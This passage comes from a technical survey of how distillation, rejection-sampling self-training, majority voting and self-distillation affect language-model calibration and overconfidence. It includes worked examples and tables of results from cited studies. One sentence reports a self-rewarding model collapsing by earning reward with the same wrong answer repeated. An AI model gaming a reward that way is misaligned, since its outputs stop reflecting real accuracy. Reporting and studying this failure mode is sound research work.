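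In instruction-following tests, the main version of CaRE-KD had the best average overlap with reference answers for four of five teacher–student pairs and the best factuality score for three. Most of its overlap gains over the strongest alternative were below one point. The code and mathematics tests measured the share of correct solutions. None of these metrics compares confidence with accuracy, so CaRE-KD's effect on calibration is still unknown.

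### One sampled answer per question

Developers who can't see a teacher's probabilities have to train the student on the teacher's text. Cui and Pei (2026) studied this approach in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, using GPT-2 as the teacher and DistilGPT2, a compressed version of it, as the student. Both models date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The questions came from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and each student normally learned from one teacher answer per question.

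In one experiment, ten students started from the same weights and learned from the teacher's answers, sampled at different temperatures. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei describe the students as overconfident. They attribute the reduced variation to training on single samples, which include only one of the answers the teacher could have given.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained 20 students on the same teacher answers, then drew 20 answers from every model. This time the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, though the paper calls the difference negligible. The evidence that students' answers vary less than their teacher's is therefore mixed. Neither experiment compared confidence with accuracy, so a student with less varied answers might even have been better calibrated if the teacher's answers were too varied.

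Training on a single sample per question makes a student overconfident if it memorises the samples. To see how large the effect can be with the 70/30 teacher, suppose the student memorises $k$ sampled answers to each question, so that the probability it gives each answer equals that answer's share of the samples.

| Samples per question | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
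| 1 | 100% | 58% | 42 points |
| 3 | 79% | 61% | 18 points |
| 5 | 75% | 63% | 11 points |

With one sample, the student is certain of the teacher's second choice 30% of the time, so it is more confident and less accurate than the teacher. More samples reduce this overconfidence and improve accuracy.

Cui and Pei tested three remedies that use several teacher answers. The simplest trains the student on all of them. Another averages the answers, and a third combines the teacher's average with the student's own, giving less weight to whichever model varies more. If the variances are $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$, the teacher's weight is

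$$w_T = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2}.$$

All three methods of using five teacher answers improved on using one. The average similarity of the student's answers to the reference answers rose from 0.319 with one teacher answer to 0.353 when the student trained on all five, and to 0.365 with either of the other methods. Variation in the student's answers also followed the teacher's more closely, with $R^2$ rising from 0.071 with one answer to 0.138, 0.144 and 0.152 with five. These values are still low, and direct fine-tuning without distillation reached 0.151.

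For calibration, training on all the samples is easier to justify than averaging them. More samples bring the student closer to the teacher's whole distribution. Averaging gives a better estimate of the teacher's typical answer, but it removes the spread that shows how uncertain the teacher was. Weighting by variance has a similar drawback, because it favours whichever model varies less, even if it is no more accurate.

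Students of the same teacher can also differ from each other. Small random changes to DistilGPT2's initial weights noticeably reduced its agreement with the teacher and made the students' answers more varied. A calibration result from a single student may therefore depend partly on the training run.

Whether a student trains on the teacher's top answer or its whole distribution matters less on easy tasks. Cui and Pei trained small classifiers on only the teacher's top label for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, and the entropy of the students' predictions stayed close to the teacher's. If a calibrated teacher assigns its top answers a probability of 99% on average, training on those answers alone adds at most one percentage point of overconfidence.

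### Copied percentages and worked solutions

A teacher's sampled answers can also include statements of confidence. Suppose a teacher writes "I'm 90% sure" after each answer and is right 90% of the time. A smaller student can easily learn to write the same sentence, but it can't learn all the facts behind the answers. If the student is right 60% of the time and still writes "90%", it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though the teacher was calibrated. To be calibrated, the student would need to give percentages that reflect its own accuracy.

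Reasoning models make it harder to measure what a student inherits, because they write out a solution before giving an answer. In the GRPO experiments described earlier, the answer's probability was close to 100% once the model had written its reasoning. Suppose a teacher's solutions lead to one answer 70% of the time and to another 30%, and the student learns these frequencies from unfiltered samples. The student's sampling confidence in the first answer will be 70%, matching the teacher's frequency, but after each solution its answer probability will be close to 100% for whichever answer that solution reached.

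A comparison between a student of a reasoning model and a model trained by reinforcement learning should therefore use sampling confidence for both, at the same temperature. It should also account for any filtering of the teacher's solutions. If the developer kept only solutions with correct final answers, the student saw only correct final answers, however often the teacher failed. None of the distillation experiments above measured the calibration of students that reason before answering, so they can't show whether such students are better calibrated than models trained by reinforcement learning.

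## Training a model on its own selected answers

A developer without a stronger teacher can have a model write its own training answers and keep only the good ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this in a loop:

1. Sample several answers to each training question from the current model.
2. Discard the answers that fail a test, such as a comparison with the known result.
3. Run ordinary SFT on the rest.
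4. Return to the first step with the new model.

STaR (2022) applied this loop to reasoning problems, where datasets often contain final answers but no worked solutions. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes two versions. Some developers restart each round of training from the base model's weights, while others continue from the previous round's model. In both versions the latest model generates the training answers, so a change in its probabilities in one round also changes the data for the next.

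### Unselected answers and the sampling temperature

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with a single token. It gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40, and each is right that often. The developer samples answers at temperature 1 and trains the model on all of them. When the first answer comes up, the training step pushes its logit up in proportion to 0.40. When the second comes up, the step pushes the first answer's logit down in proportion to 0.60. The average push is

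$$0.60 \times 0.40 - 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.$$

The same is true of answers of any length. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the general form,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0,$$

which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Systematic sharpening must therefore come from the sampling temperature, the filter or overfitting.

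Chance can still change the model. A small sample may contain the first answer 70% of the time instead of 60%, and a model that fits this sample exactly will start the next round at 70%. An answer that never comes up in one round disappears from the data permanently. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that exact self-imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve, but that repeatedly replacing the data with finite samples can reduce diversity.

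Lowering the temperature systematically increases overconfidence with each round of training. As in the previous section, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so the first answer makes up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the training data in the first round. If the model fits the data exactly in each round, its probability for that answer rises to 0.69 in the first round, 0.84 in the second and 0.96 in the third. The first answer is still right on 60% of the questions, so the overconfidence gap grows from zero to 9, 24 and then 36 points.

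This model would still seem to improve on a benchmark that scores one random sample per question. Its accuracy rises from $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ at the start to 59% after three rounds, because by then it rarely writes the second answer.

Overfitting can sharpen the model's distribution even when the training answers are sampled at temperature 1, as it can with a student that memorises one sampled answer per question. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B's answers became less diverse during long SFT. The share of distinct answers among 100 sampled solutions to each GSM8K test problem fell steadily, and the model came to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning.

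### Majority votes and correctness checks

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can filter by majority vote. In the example, the model answers each question five times and the developer keeps one copy of the most common answer. The first answer wins 68% of these votes. After training on the winners, the model's probability for it is 0.68, almost the same as with a temperature of 0.5. Two more rounds raise it to 0.81 and then 0.95. The votes contain no information about which answer is right, so accuracy on these questions stays at 60%.

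A correctness check adds information from outside the model. Training on the checked answers can raise both confidence and accuracy on the training questions, since near-certainty is justified when the model has memorised the correct answers. On new questions of the same kind, the effect depends on how many correct answers the developer keeps.

If the developer keeps every correct sample, questions that the model answers correctly more often contribute more examples. The first answer is right on 60% of the questions, and 60% of the samples for those questions are kept. The second is right on the other 40%, where 40% of the samples are kept. The first answer therefore makes up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the data, the same share as at temperature 0.5. Keeping one correct sample per question gives every question the same weight, so the first answer makes up 60% of the data and the model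 stays calibrated.

The table gives the model's probability for the first answer after each round. These probabilities hold if the model fits the frequencies in its data exactly, without memorising individual questions, and the developer samples until at least one answer passes.

| Training answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
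| All samples, temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Winner of a five-sample vote | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Every correct sample | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| One correct sample per question | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The imbalance between questions also occurs in practice. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that drawing the same number of samples for every problem biases the accepted solutions towards easy problems.

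The example leaves out the main reason for using a correctness check, which is to teach the model to solve more problems. A correct solution may contain a method that works on other problems, so training on it can also raise accuracy on new questions. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found some improvement of this kind after training Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task. On the test set, the model trained by rejection sampling scored 10.9 points below one trained with GRPO, and running three rounds of rejection sampling recovered 3.2 of those points.

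The gain may not extend far beyond the training problems. In *Progress or Regress?* (2024), repeated SFT on GSM8K significantly reduced accuracy on algebra problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, and widened the performance gap between easy and hard problems. If a model became more confident on GSM8K and stayed that confident on algebra, it would be overconfident there, but these results cover only accuracy.

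Training on majority votes can lower accuracy even on the task being trained. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads text and images repeatedly wrote seven solutions to each question and trained on the consensus answer, and its accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that its solutions were too similar, so training on them concentrated probability on the same tokens and reinforced early mistakes.

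*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a related problem in reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers eventually led to collapse, because the model could earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer repeatedly. Training was much more stable when the majority answers were computed once, from the original model. In the worked example, fixing the majority answers this way would hold the probability at 0.68 instead of letting it climb to 0.95.

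### The theory of sharpening

Training a model on its own output can't add information that the model lacks, but it sometimes raises accuracy. To account for this, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain that a model can easily compute the probability of a given text, but finding the most likely complete text is computationally intractable in the worst case. A model may therefore assign a high probability to a good solution and still rarely write it.

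Huang and colleagues call a score that comes from the model itself a self-reward. The simplest is the log probability of the response under the base model,

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

The SFT-Sharpening algorithm samples $N$ responses to each prompt and trains the model on the one with the highest self-reward. Majority voting fits the same scheme if the self-reward is the total probability of all responses with the same final answer, which is the base model's sampling confidence in that answer.

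A model is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if it gives the base model's most likely response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of prompts. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, it gives that response at least 90% probability on at least 95% of prompts, so its average confidence in the response over all prompts is at least 85.5%. The definition doesn't depend on whether the response is right, so a fully sharpened model is calibrated only if its accuracy happens to roughly match its confidence.

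Sharpening requires the best response to turn up among the samples. The theory measures this by the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most likely response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, and a developer needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. The paper proves that any method that only samples and scores the base model's responses needs a total number of samples that grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$ in the worst case, and that SFT-Sharpening comes close to this limit.

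A reinforcement-learning version maximises the same self-reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. Its optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this squares the probabilities, as sampling at temperature 0.5 did in the one-token example, but it applies to complete responses.

Sharpening can improve accuracy on long solutions, because choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely solution, but it can't improve on greedy decoding for one-token answers, where greedy decoding already returns the most likely answer. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the most likely of 50 sampled responses did better than the original model with greedy decoding. Phi-3.5-Mini improved by 19% on MATH, 12% on the logic problems of ProntoQA and 2% on GSM8K, while Mistral-7B improved by 9% on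 MATH. These are relative gains, and they are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. The researchers also found that correct responses tended to be more probable than wrong ones, which is the condition for sharpening to help. They did not measure calibration.

### Self-distillation as regularization

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies a different setting, regression with a squared loss and a penalty that favours simple functions. A function is fit to the data, its predictions replace the original labels, and a second function is fit to them. The second function's predictions are smaller than the first's.

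One can write the predictions as a sum of patterns. In round $t$, refitting multiplies the size of pattern $i$ by

$$\frac{d_i}{c_t + d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is larger for patterns that the penalty allows more easily, and $c_t > 0$ is the weight of the penalty in that round. If $c_t$ stayed at 1, a pattern with $d_i = 9$ would keep 73% of its size after three rounds, while one with $d_i = 1$ would keep 12.5%. The patterns that fade first are often noise, so a few rounds can reduce overfitting. Further rounds remove real structure as well, and eventually the function predicts zero everywhere. Test accuracy in the paper's image classifiers also rose at first and then fell.

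The two theories differ because Mobahi and colleagues train the model on all of its numerical predictions, which a penalty shrinks, while sharpening trains it only on its highest-scoring responses, which raises their probability. Without a penalty or a selection step, neither loop would change the model. For example, a regression that fits its own predictions exactly returns the same function. Neither theory directly covers self-distillation in which the teacher has seen the solution, because that teacher has information the student lacks.

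### Five rounds without a correctness filter

Few experiments that train a language model on its own answers over repeated rounds measure its calibration. Most report accuracy, entropy or the number of distinct answers instead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECE rises over rounds of self-improvement, but in those rounds the model revises its answers in response to prompts, and its weights don't change. The paper's fine-tuned models were trained on a fixed dataset.

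The most direct evidence comes from Sumit and colleagues, who ran five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, the model answered 3,000 trivia and search questions, and they trained it on all its answers for two epochs with LoRA. They sampled at temperature 1 but set top-p to 0.95, which leaves out the least likely tokens at each step. They tested calibration on 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU.

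The original model's accuracy on the test was 57.3%, but its mean confidence was already 96.3% and had little room to rise. Self-training raised its ECE by only 0.015. To make changes in calibration easier to see, the researchers roughly calibrated the original model by temperature scaling, then applied the same temperature to the final model. After this rescaling, the standard loop produced an overconfidence gap of 4.9 points. Overall accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

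The researchers also changed one part of the loop at a time. The table shows how much of the entropy in the model's own training answers remained from one round to the next, and the overconfidence gap on the corrected scale after five rounds. An asterisk marks results from a single run; the others are averages of three runs.

| Training loop | Entropy kept per round | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|
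| Standard (two epochs, top-p 0.95) | 80% | +4.9 points |
| Without top-p* | 86% | +2.6 points |
| Random half of the answers, two epochs | 88% | −0.3 points |
| One epoch | 94% | −1.7 points |
| One epoch, without top-p* | 100% | −7.3 points |
| More confident half of the answers, two epochs* | 83% | +4.6 points |
| Half of the answers from the original dataset | 131% | −19.0 points |

Entropy stayed constant once the researchers removed both top-p and the second epoch, as the zero-average argument implies. The second epoch mattered more than top-p. It moved the model towards the same sampled answers a second time, and the run on a random half of the answers shows that the extra training steps alone don't explain the effect.

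However, the run that lost no entropy still ended up underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice test. The model's uncertainty about its own short answers can change separately from its confidence in option letters.

Selecting the more confident half of the answers produced more overconfidence than selecting a random half. The sharpening theory predicts this difference, but the result comes from one run. Mixing in the datasets' own answers had the largest effect and made the model strongly underconfident.

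### Filters that check correctness

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (*EpiCaR*, 2026) measured calibration before and after three rounds of STaR on MATH, keeping only solutions with the correct final answer. After each solution, they measured confidence as P(True), here the probability of "yes". The last column shows their method, which adds a second kind of training example.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after STaR | ECE before | ECE after STaR | ECE after EpiCaR |
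|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3 3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Training only on correct solutions greatly worsened calibration in one of the six models Yeom and colleagues tested, Qwen3 4B, and slightly worsened it in Qwen3 1.7B, though they describe the loss as substantial. The Llama models hardly changed in accuracy or ECE, so the training may have had little effect on them. In Qwen3 4B, ECE nearly tripled, but confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.68 to 0.77.

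STaR trains a model to write solutions, not to judge them, so it can affect the probability of "yes" only indirectly. Sampling confidence would measure sharpening more directly, but the comparison doesn't include it.

EpiCaR also keeps the wrong solutions and trains the model to judge whether each attempt is correct. It pairs every attempt with the question "Is the answer correct?" and the target "yes" or "no", so log loss rewards calibrated judgments. This gave a lower ECE than STaR in the four larger models and a higher ECE in the two smallest. Qwen3 4B still had a higher ECE than before training.

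Experiments that track entropy have found different effects from a correctness filter. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested RAFT++, a method that trains only on correct solutions. Entropy fell much faster than with GRPO, and accuracy improved quickly at first, then levelled off.

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own shortest correct solutions to 1,500 GSM8K problems, each of which it had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. In all three runs, the entropy of its final answers rose, and 32 attempts at a test problem produced on average 0.56 more distinct answers than before. Each problem has one right answer, so the additional answers were wrong, and the share of correct attempts fell by one or two percentage points. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced both entropy and the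 number of distinct answers in every run.

The number of solutions kept per problem could explain part of this disagreement. Methods like RAFT usually keep every correct solution, while Rath and colleagues kept one per problem. Only the first approach sharpens the model in the worked example. Rath and colleagues' choice of the shortest solution may also have moved the model away from its usual way of writing. The two studies differ in other ways, and neither compared confidence with accuracy. An experiment could test this explanation by running both filters on the same model and problems, then measuring sampling confidence on new problems after each round.

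## Distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer

In one form of self-distillation, the teacher sees a worked solution and the student doesn't, so the training signal contains more than the model's own answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes models overconfident, because the student learns to be as certain as the teacher without having seen the solution. Schulman made a similar argument about demonstrators who know more than the model. The measurements support only part of the overconfidence claim, because stated confidence rose after distillation but accuracy usually rose by more, so the overconfidence gap shrank.

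### One model in both roles

The method is on-policy distillation with the same model, or in practice a moving average of its recent weights, as the teacher. The student sees only the question $x$ and ends its answer $y$ with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The teacher also sees extra information $z$, such as a correct solution, when it computes its probabilities for the student's answer. The loss is the reverse KL divergence at each position, averaged over questions, extra information and the student's answers:

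$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\bigr)\right].$$

The sum includes the tokens of the confidence line, so the student also learns from the number that the teacher would have stated.

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the extra information is a demonstration from the dataset. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the student attempts each question several times, and the teacher sees an attempt that passed a check. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on four-option chemistry questions and on "tool use", a task in which the model has to choose the right function call for a user's request.

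### The information-gap argument

One of the theory's three propositions is that nobody can work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone if the extra information helps predict whether the answer will be right. Suppose a teacher succeeds 90% of the time with a good hint and 10% of the time with a bad one, and the two are equally common. A student that sees only the question can't know which hint the teacher had, so its best estimate under squared error is 50%. The proof assumes that the teacher's chances average out to the student's own success rate, which makes the best estimate calibrated. Zhang and colleagues argue that distillation doesn't lead the student to this estimate, because the loss compares student and teacher one example at a time.

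The extra information lowers the entropy of the teacher's answers on average, if it helps predict which answer the teacher will write. This follows from the definition of mutual information. Whether the student's distribution then becomes too sharp depends on the loss. A student that can't tell two cases apart learns the teacher's average probability under forward KL divergence, but can become overconfident under reverse KL. If 70% of the solutions to a kind of problem use one method and 30% use another, and the teacher gives 99% to whichever it has seen, reverse KL leads the student to give the more common method 86% rather than 70%.

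*PAST* (2026) describes a case in which a completely certain teacher does not change the student. The student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same, which for ten bits happens once in 512 attempts on average. A teacher that knows the last bit of the student's attempt always succeeds by writing that bit every time. But from the student's side, each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the student is already at the optimum under the forward divergence.

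The remaining proposition is that if helpful information $z$ never lowers the average chance of success and raises it on some questions, the teacher's average chance of success is higher than the student's. The difference can be large. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reasoning model solved 30% of hard mathematics problems alone and 98% when shown the solution. A confidence of 98% would match the teacher's accuracy but exceed the student's by 68 percentage points.

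However, this compares the student's answers with answers the teacher would write itself. During training the teacher reads the student's answer and could check it against the solution. A teacher that gave a confidence of 1 after right answers and 0 after wrong ones would have no upward bias, because its average confidence would equal the student's success rate.

Whether confidence rises therefore depends on whether the teacher checks the answer or just sounds certain. In the SDFT tool-use prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the demonstration ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher could copy. They report no run without that line, so the rise in confidence may come more from copying the number than from seeing the solution.

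### Higher confidence but smaller gaps

The table gives the results on the task each model was trained for.

| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | none | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 points | 0.587 |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 points | 0.486 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 points | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | none | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 points | 0.324 |
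| | SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 points | 0.321 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | 31.1 points | 0.298 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | none | 33.8% | 83.1% | 49.3 points | 0.492 |
| | SDFT | 45.2% | 88.2% | 43.0 points | 0.429 |
| | SDPO | 63.0% | 94.9% | 31.9 points | 0.286 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | none | 54.4% | 91.1% | 36.7 points | 0.367 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 98.1% | 30.5 points | 0.304 |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 98.5% | 30.5 points | 0.314 |

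Overconfidence fell after distillation in Zhang and colleagues' figures, although they write that distillation systematically worsens it. Confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the model before distillation, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight, as did the ECE. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised confidence by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, which left the model less overconfident than before but still badly so.

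Some of these changes are too small to mean much. The SDFT accuracies on tool use are consistent with a test of 68 questions, where each question is worth 1.5 points, so Qwen3-8B's gap there hardly changed. Two of the SDPO rows also contain an error, because their ECEs (0.298 and 0.286) are smaller than their gaps (0.311 and 0.319), which is impossible.

The starting models' stated confidence already averaged between 83% and 97%. This left little room for it to rise, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could widen substantially only if accuracy fell. Distilling a model that starts out calibrated would be a better test of the theory.

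A comparison with GRPO also gives little support to the information-gap argument. GRPO has no teacher, yet ECE was higher after GRPO than after SDPO in three of the four cases. The exception was Olmo-3 on tool use, where ECE was 0.286 after GRPO and 0.314 after SDPO.

Distillation had mixed effects on how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Strict pairwise ranking (SPR) is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as failures. SDFT raised SPR in two cases and lowered it in two. The larger fall was for Qwen3-8B on tool use, from 0.396 to 0.085, because its stated confidence was near the maximum whether its answer was right or wrong. SPR rose in all four SDPO runs.

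The best evidence of harm comes from models tested on a different task, or trained on one task and then another. In six of these eight SDFT results, the gap between confidence and accuracy was wider than the untrained model's, although five of the six differences were under three points. The sixth was about eight points, and in that case the model did carry over the confidence without the skill. After training on tool use, Olmo-3's confidence on chemistry questions rose from 83.1% to 90.3%, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 33.8% to 32.9%.

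The paper also reports a "scaling law of miscalibration", based on a survey of 12 released models on the chemistry questions. Eight had an ECE above 0.2. But Claude Opus 4.6 was both the most accurate (83.8%) and the best calibrated (ECE 0.027), and GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.080. The survey doesn't compare any of these models before and after distillation, so it can't show that distillation caused the overconfidence of the others.

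### Replacing the stated confidence with a success rate

The proposed remedy is calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), which keeps the teacher's signal for the answer but changes the confidence the student learns to state. For example, if a checker accepts three of the student's eight attempts at a question, the student's measured success rate is 0.375. If the student's training answer ends with "Confidence: 0.95", CaOPD replaces 0.95 with 0.375. It makes the same change in the solution or demonstration shown to the teacher, then computes the usual loss on the edited text. CaOPD updates the rate from new attempts as the student improves.

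The number describes the question as a whole, so all eight attempts would get a target of 0.375, including the three correct ones. EpiCaR instead trains the model to judge each attempt separately.

A success rate from few attempts is a coarse target, since a single attempt can only give 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 32 attempts per question. The models remained overconfident with up to four, and going beyond eight brought little improvement. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so CaOPD can reuse them, but with SDFT it has to generate eight more.

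The next table compares each method without and with CaOPD.

| Model and task | Method | Accuracy | ECE | SPR | Gap with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | 49.1% / 50.0% | 0.486 / 0.266 | 0.387 / 0.599 | −11.8 points |
| | SDPO | 80.6% / 80.3% | 0.157 / 0.141 | 0.571 / 0.669 | −3.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% / 70.6% | 0.321 / 0.228 | 0.085 / 0.555 | −0.7 points |
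| | SDPO | 66.2% / 70.9% | 0.298 / 0.133 | 0.504 / 0.573 | −5.7 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | 45.2% / 44.8% | 0.429 / 0.176 | 0.397 / 0.568 | +8.1 points |
| | SDPO | 63.0% / 64.0% | 0.286 / 0.241 | 0.505 / 0.654 | +22.7 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% / 72.1% | 0.304 / 0.177 | 0.503 / 0.580 | +17.0 points |
| | SDPO | 68.0% / 67.6% | 0.314 / 0.180 | 0.494 / 0.562 | +11.0 points |

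CaOPD lowered ECE and raised SPR in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Olmo-3 remained overconfident throughout, by as much as 22.7 points on science questions after SDPO. Qwen3-8B became underconfident. On tool use, its gap was only −0.7 points, but its ECE was still 0.228.

A model that stated its overall accuracy $a$ after every answer would have a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.250 at 50% accuracy. With SDFT and CaOPD, Qwen3-8B scored 0.281 on science, so its confidence values were worse than that constant. The same was true in two of the other three SDFT cases. CaOPD beat the constant in all four SDPO cases. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.134 on science, compared with 0.158 for the constant.

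CaOPD also compared well with RLCR, a reinforcement-learning method that includes a Brier penalty in the reward. RLCR had the lower ECE in one case, Olmo-3 on science (0.229 against 0.241), but accuracy there was 53.4% with RLCR and 64.0% with CaOPD.

The improvement carried over only partly to new tasks. Models trained on one task with SDFT and CaOPD and tested on the other had an ECE between 0.31 and 0.37 in all four cases. This was much better than SDFT alone on chemistry (0.574 and 0.599), but only slightly better on tool use. Training on the two tasks in sequence gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.126 on chemistry, compared with 0.513 for SDFT alone. But Olmo-3, trained on chemistry and then tool use, was 25 points underconfident on tool use, and its ECE of 0.285 was hardly better than the 0.294 for SDFT alone.

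CaOPD needs a way to check the student's answers. For tasks without an automatic checker, Zhang and colleagues propose counting how many of the student's attempts agree with an answer from the teacher. With Qwen3-8B and SDFT, this gave an ECE of 0.271 on science and 0.240 on tool use, close to the results with a checker. However, the teacher had seen the correct demonstration, so the test doesn't show how well this works when nobody has a reliable answer.

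### Lost expressions of doubt

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" before they reconsider a step. Kim and colleagues studied how extra information affects the use of such expressions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used 100 mathematics problems that the model solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts, and counted occurrences of ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check".

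| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Part of this fall comes from shorter answers, but the words also became rarer, from 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

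The researchers then trained the model by SFT on 800 correct answers written without help, or on 800 written with the full solution in view. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and 20.2% after training on the aided ones. All the training answers were correct, so the harm came from how they reached the result. The aided answers were also about one-sixth as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words of doubt.

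In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but penalised the ten words wherever they appeared, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though less than with SDPO. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), several of the same researchers told models to reason without expressing doubt, then trained them on 800 of their own correct answers. No model was given a solution, yet AIME scores fell for all five, in one case from 80.0% to 43.3%.

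SDPO with the full solution reduced the 7B model's AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. One problem was to count the ways to fill a six-cell grid with digits so that the rows and columns add up to given totals. The SDPO model worked out what the row totals required, but missed a further restriction from the columns and answered 1,000. The GRPO model kept going back over its work and found the correct answer, 45.

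On narrower tasks, SDPO can raise accuracy while removing expressions of doubt. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the problems. SDPO had done well on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question, whereas their mathematics training set had 14,000 different problems and the tests contained new ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with short answers, but with 512 problems it fell behind GRPO.

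This suggests that the overconfidence gap might widen on tasks the model wasn't trained for. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested models on the tasks they were trained for, and accuracy rose. If accuracy on varied mathematics problems falls by 40% and stated confidence stays high, the gap will grow. But Kim and colleagues measured neither stated confidence nor ECE, and words of doubt are a poor substitute for either, since a model that writes "wait" may check a step and end up certain.

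They did measure the average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which bears on the claim that distillation sharpens the student. In the DeepSeek model it fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after SDPO and rose to 0.401 after GRPO. The missing words explain little of the drop, because they made up only 1.4% of the tokens. In Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off, entropy barely changed after SDPO, from 0.100 to 0.099, so SDPO sharpened only one of the two models.

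### Tests by other groups

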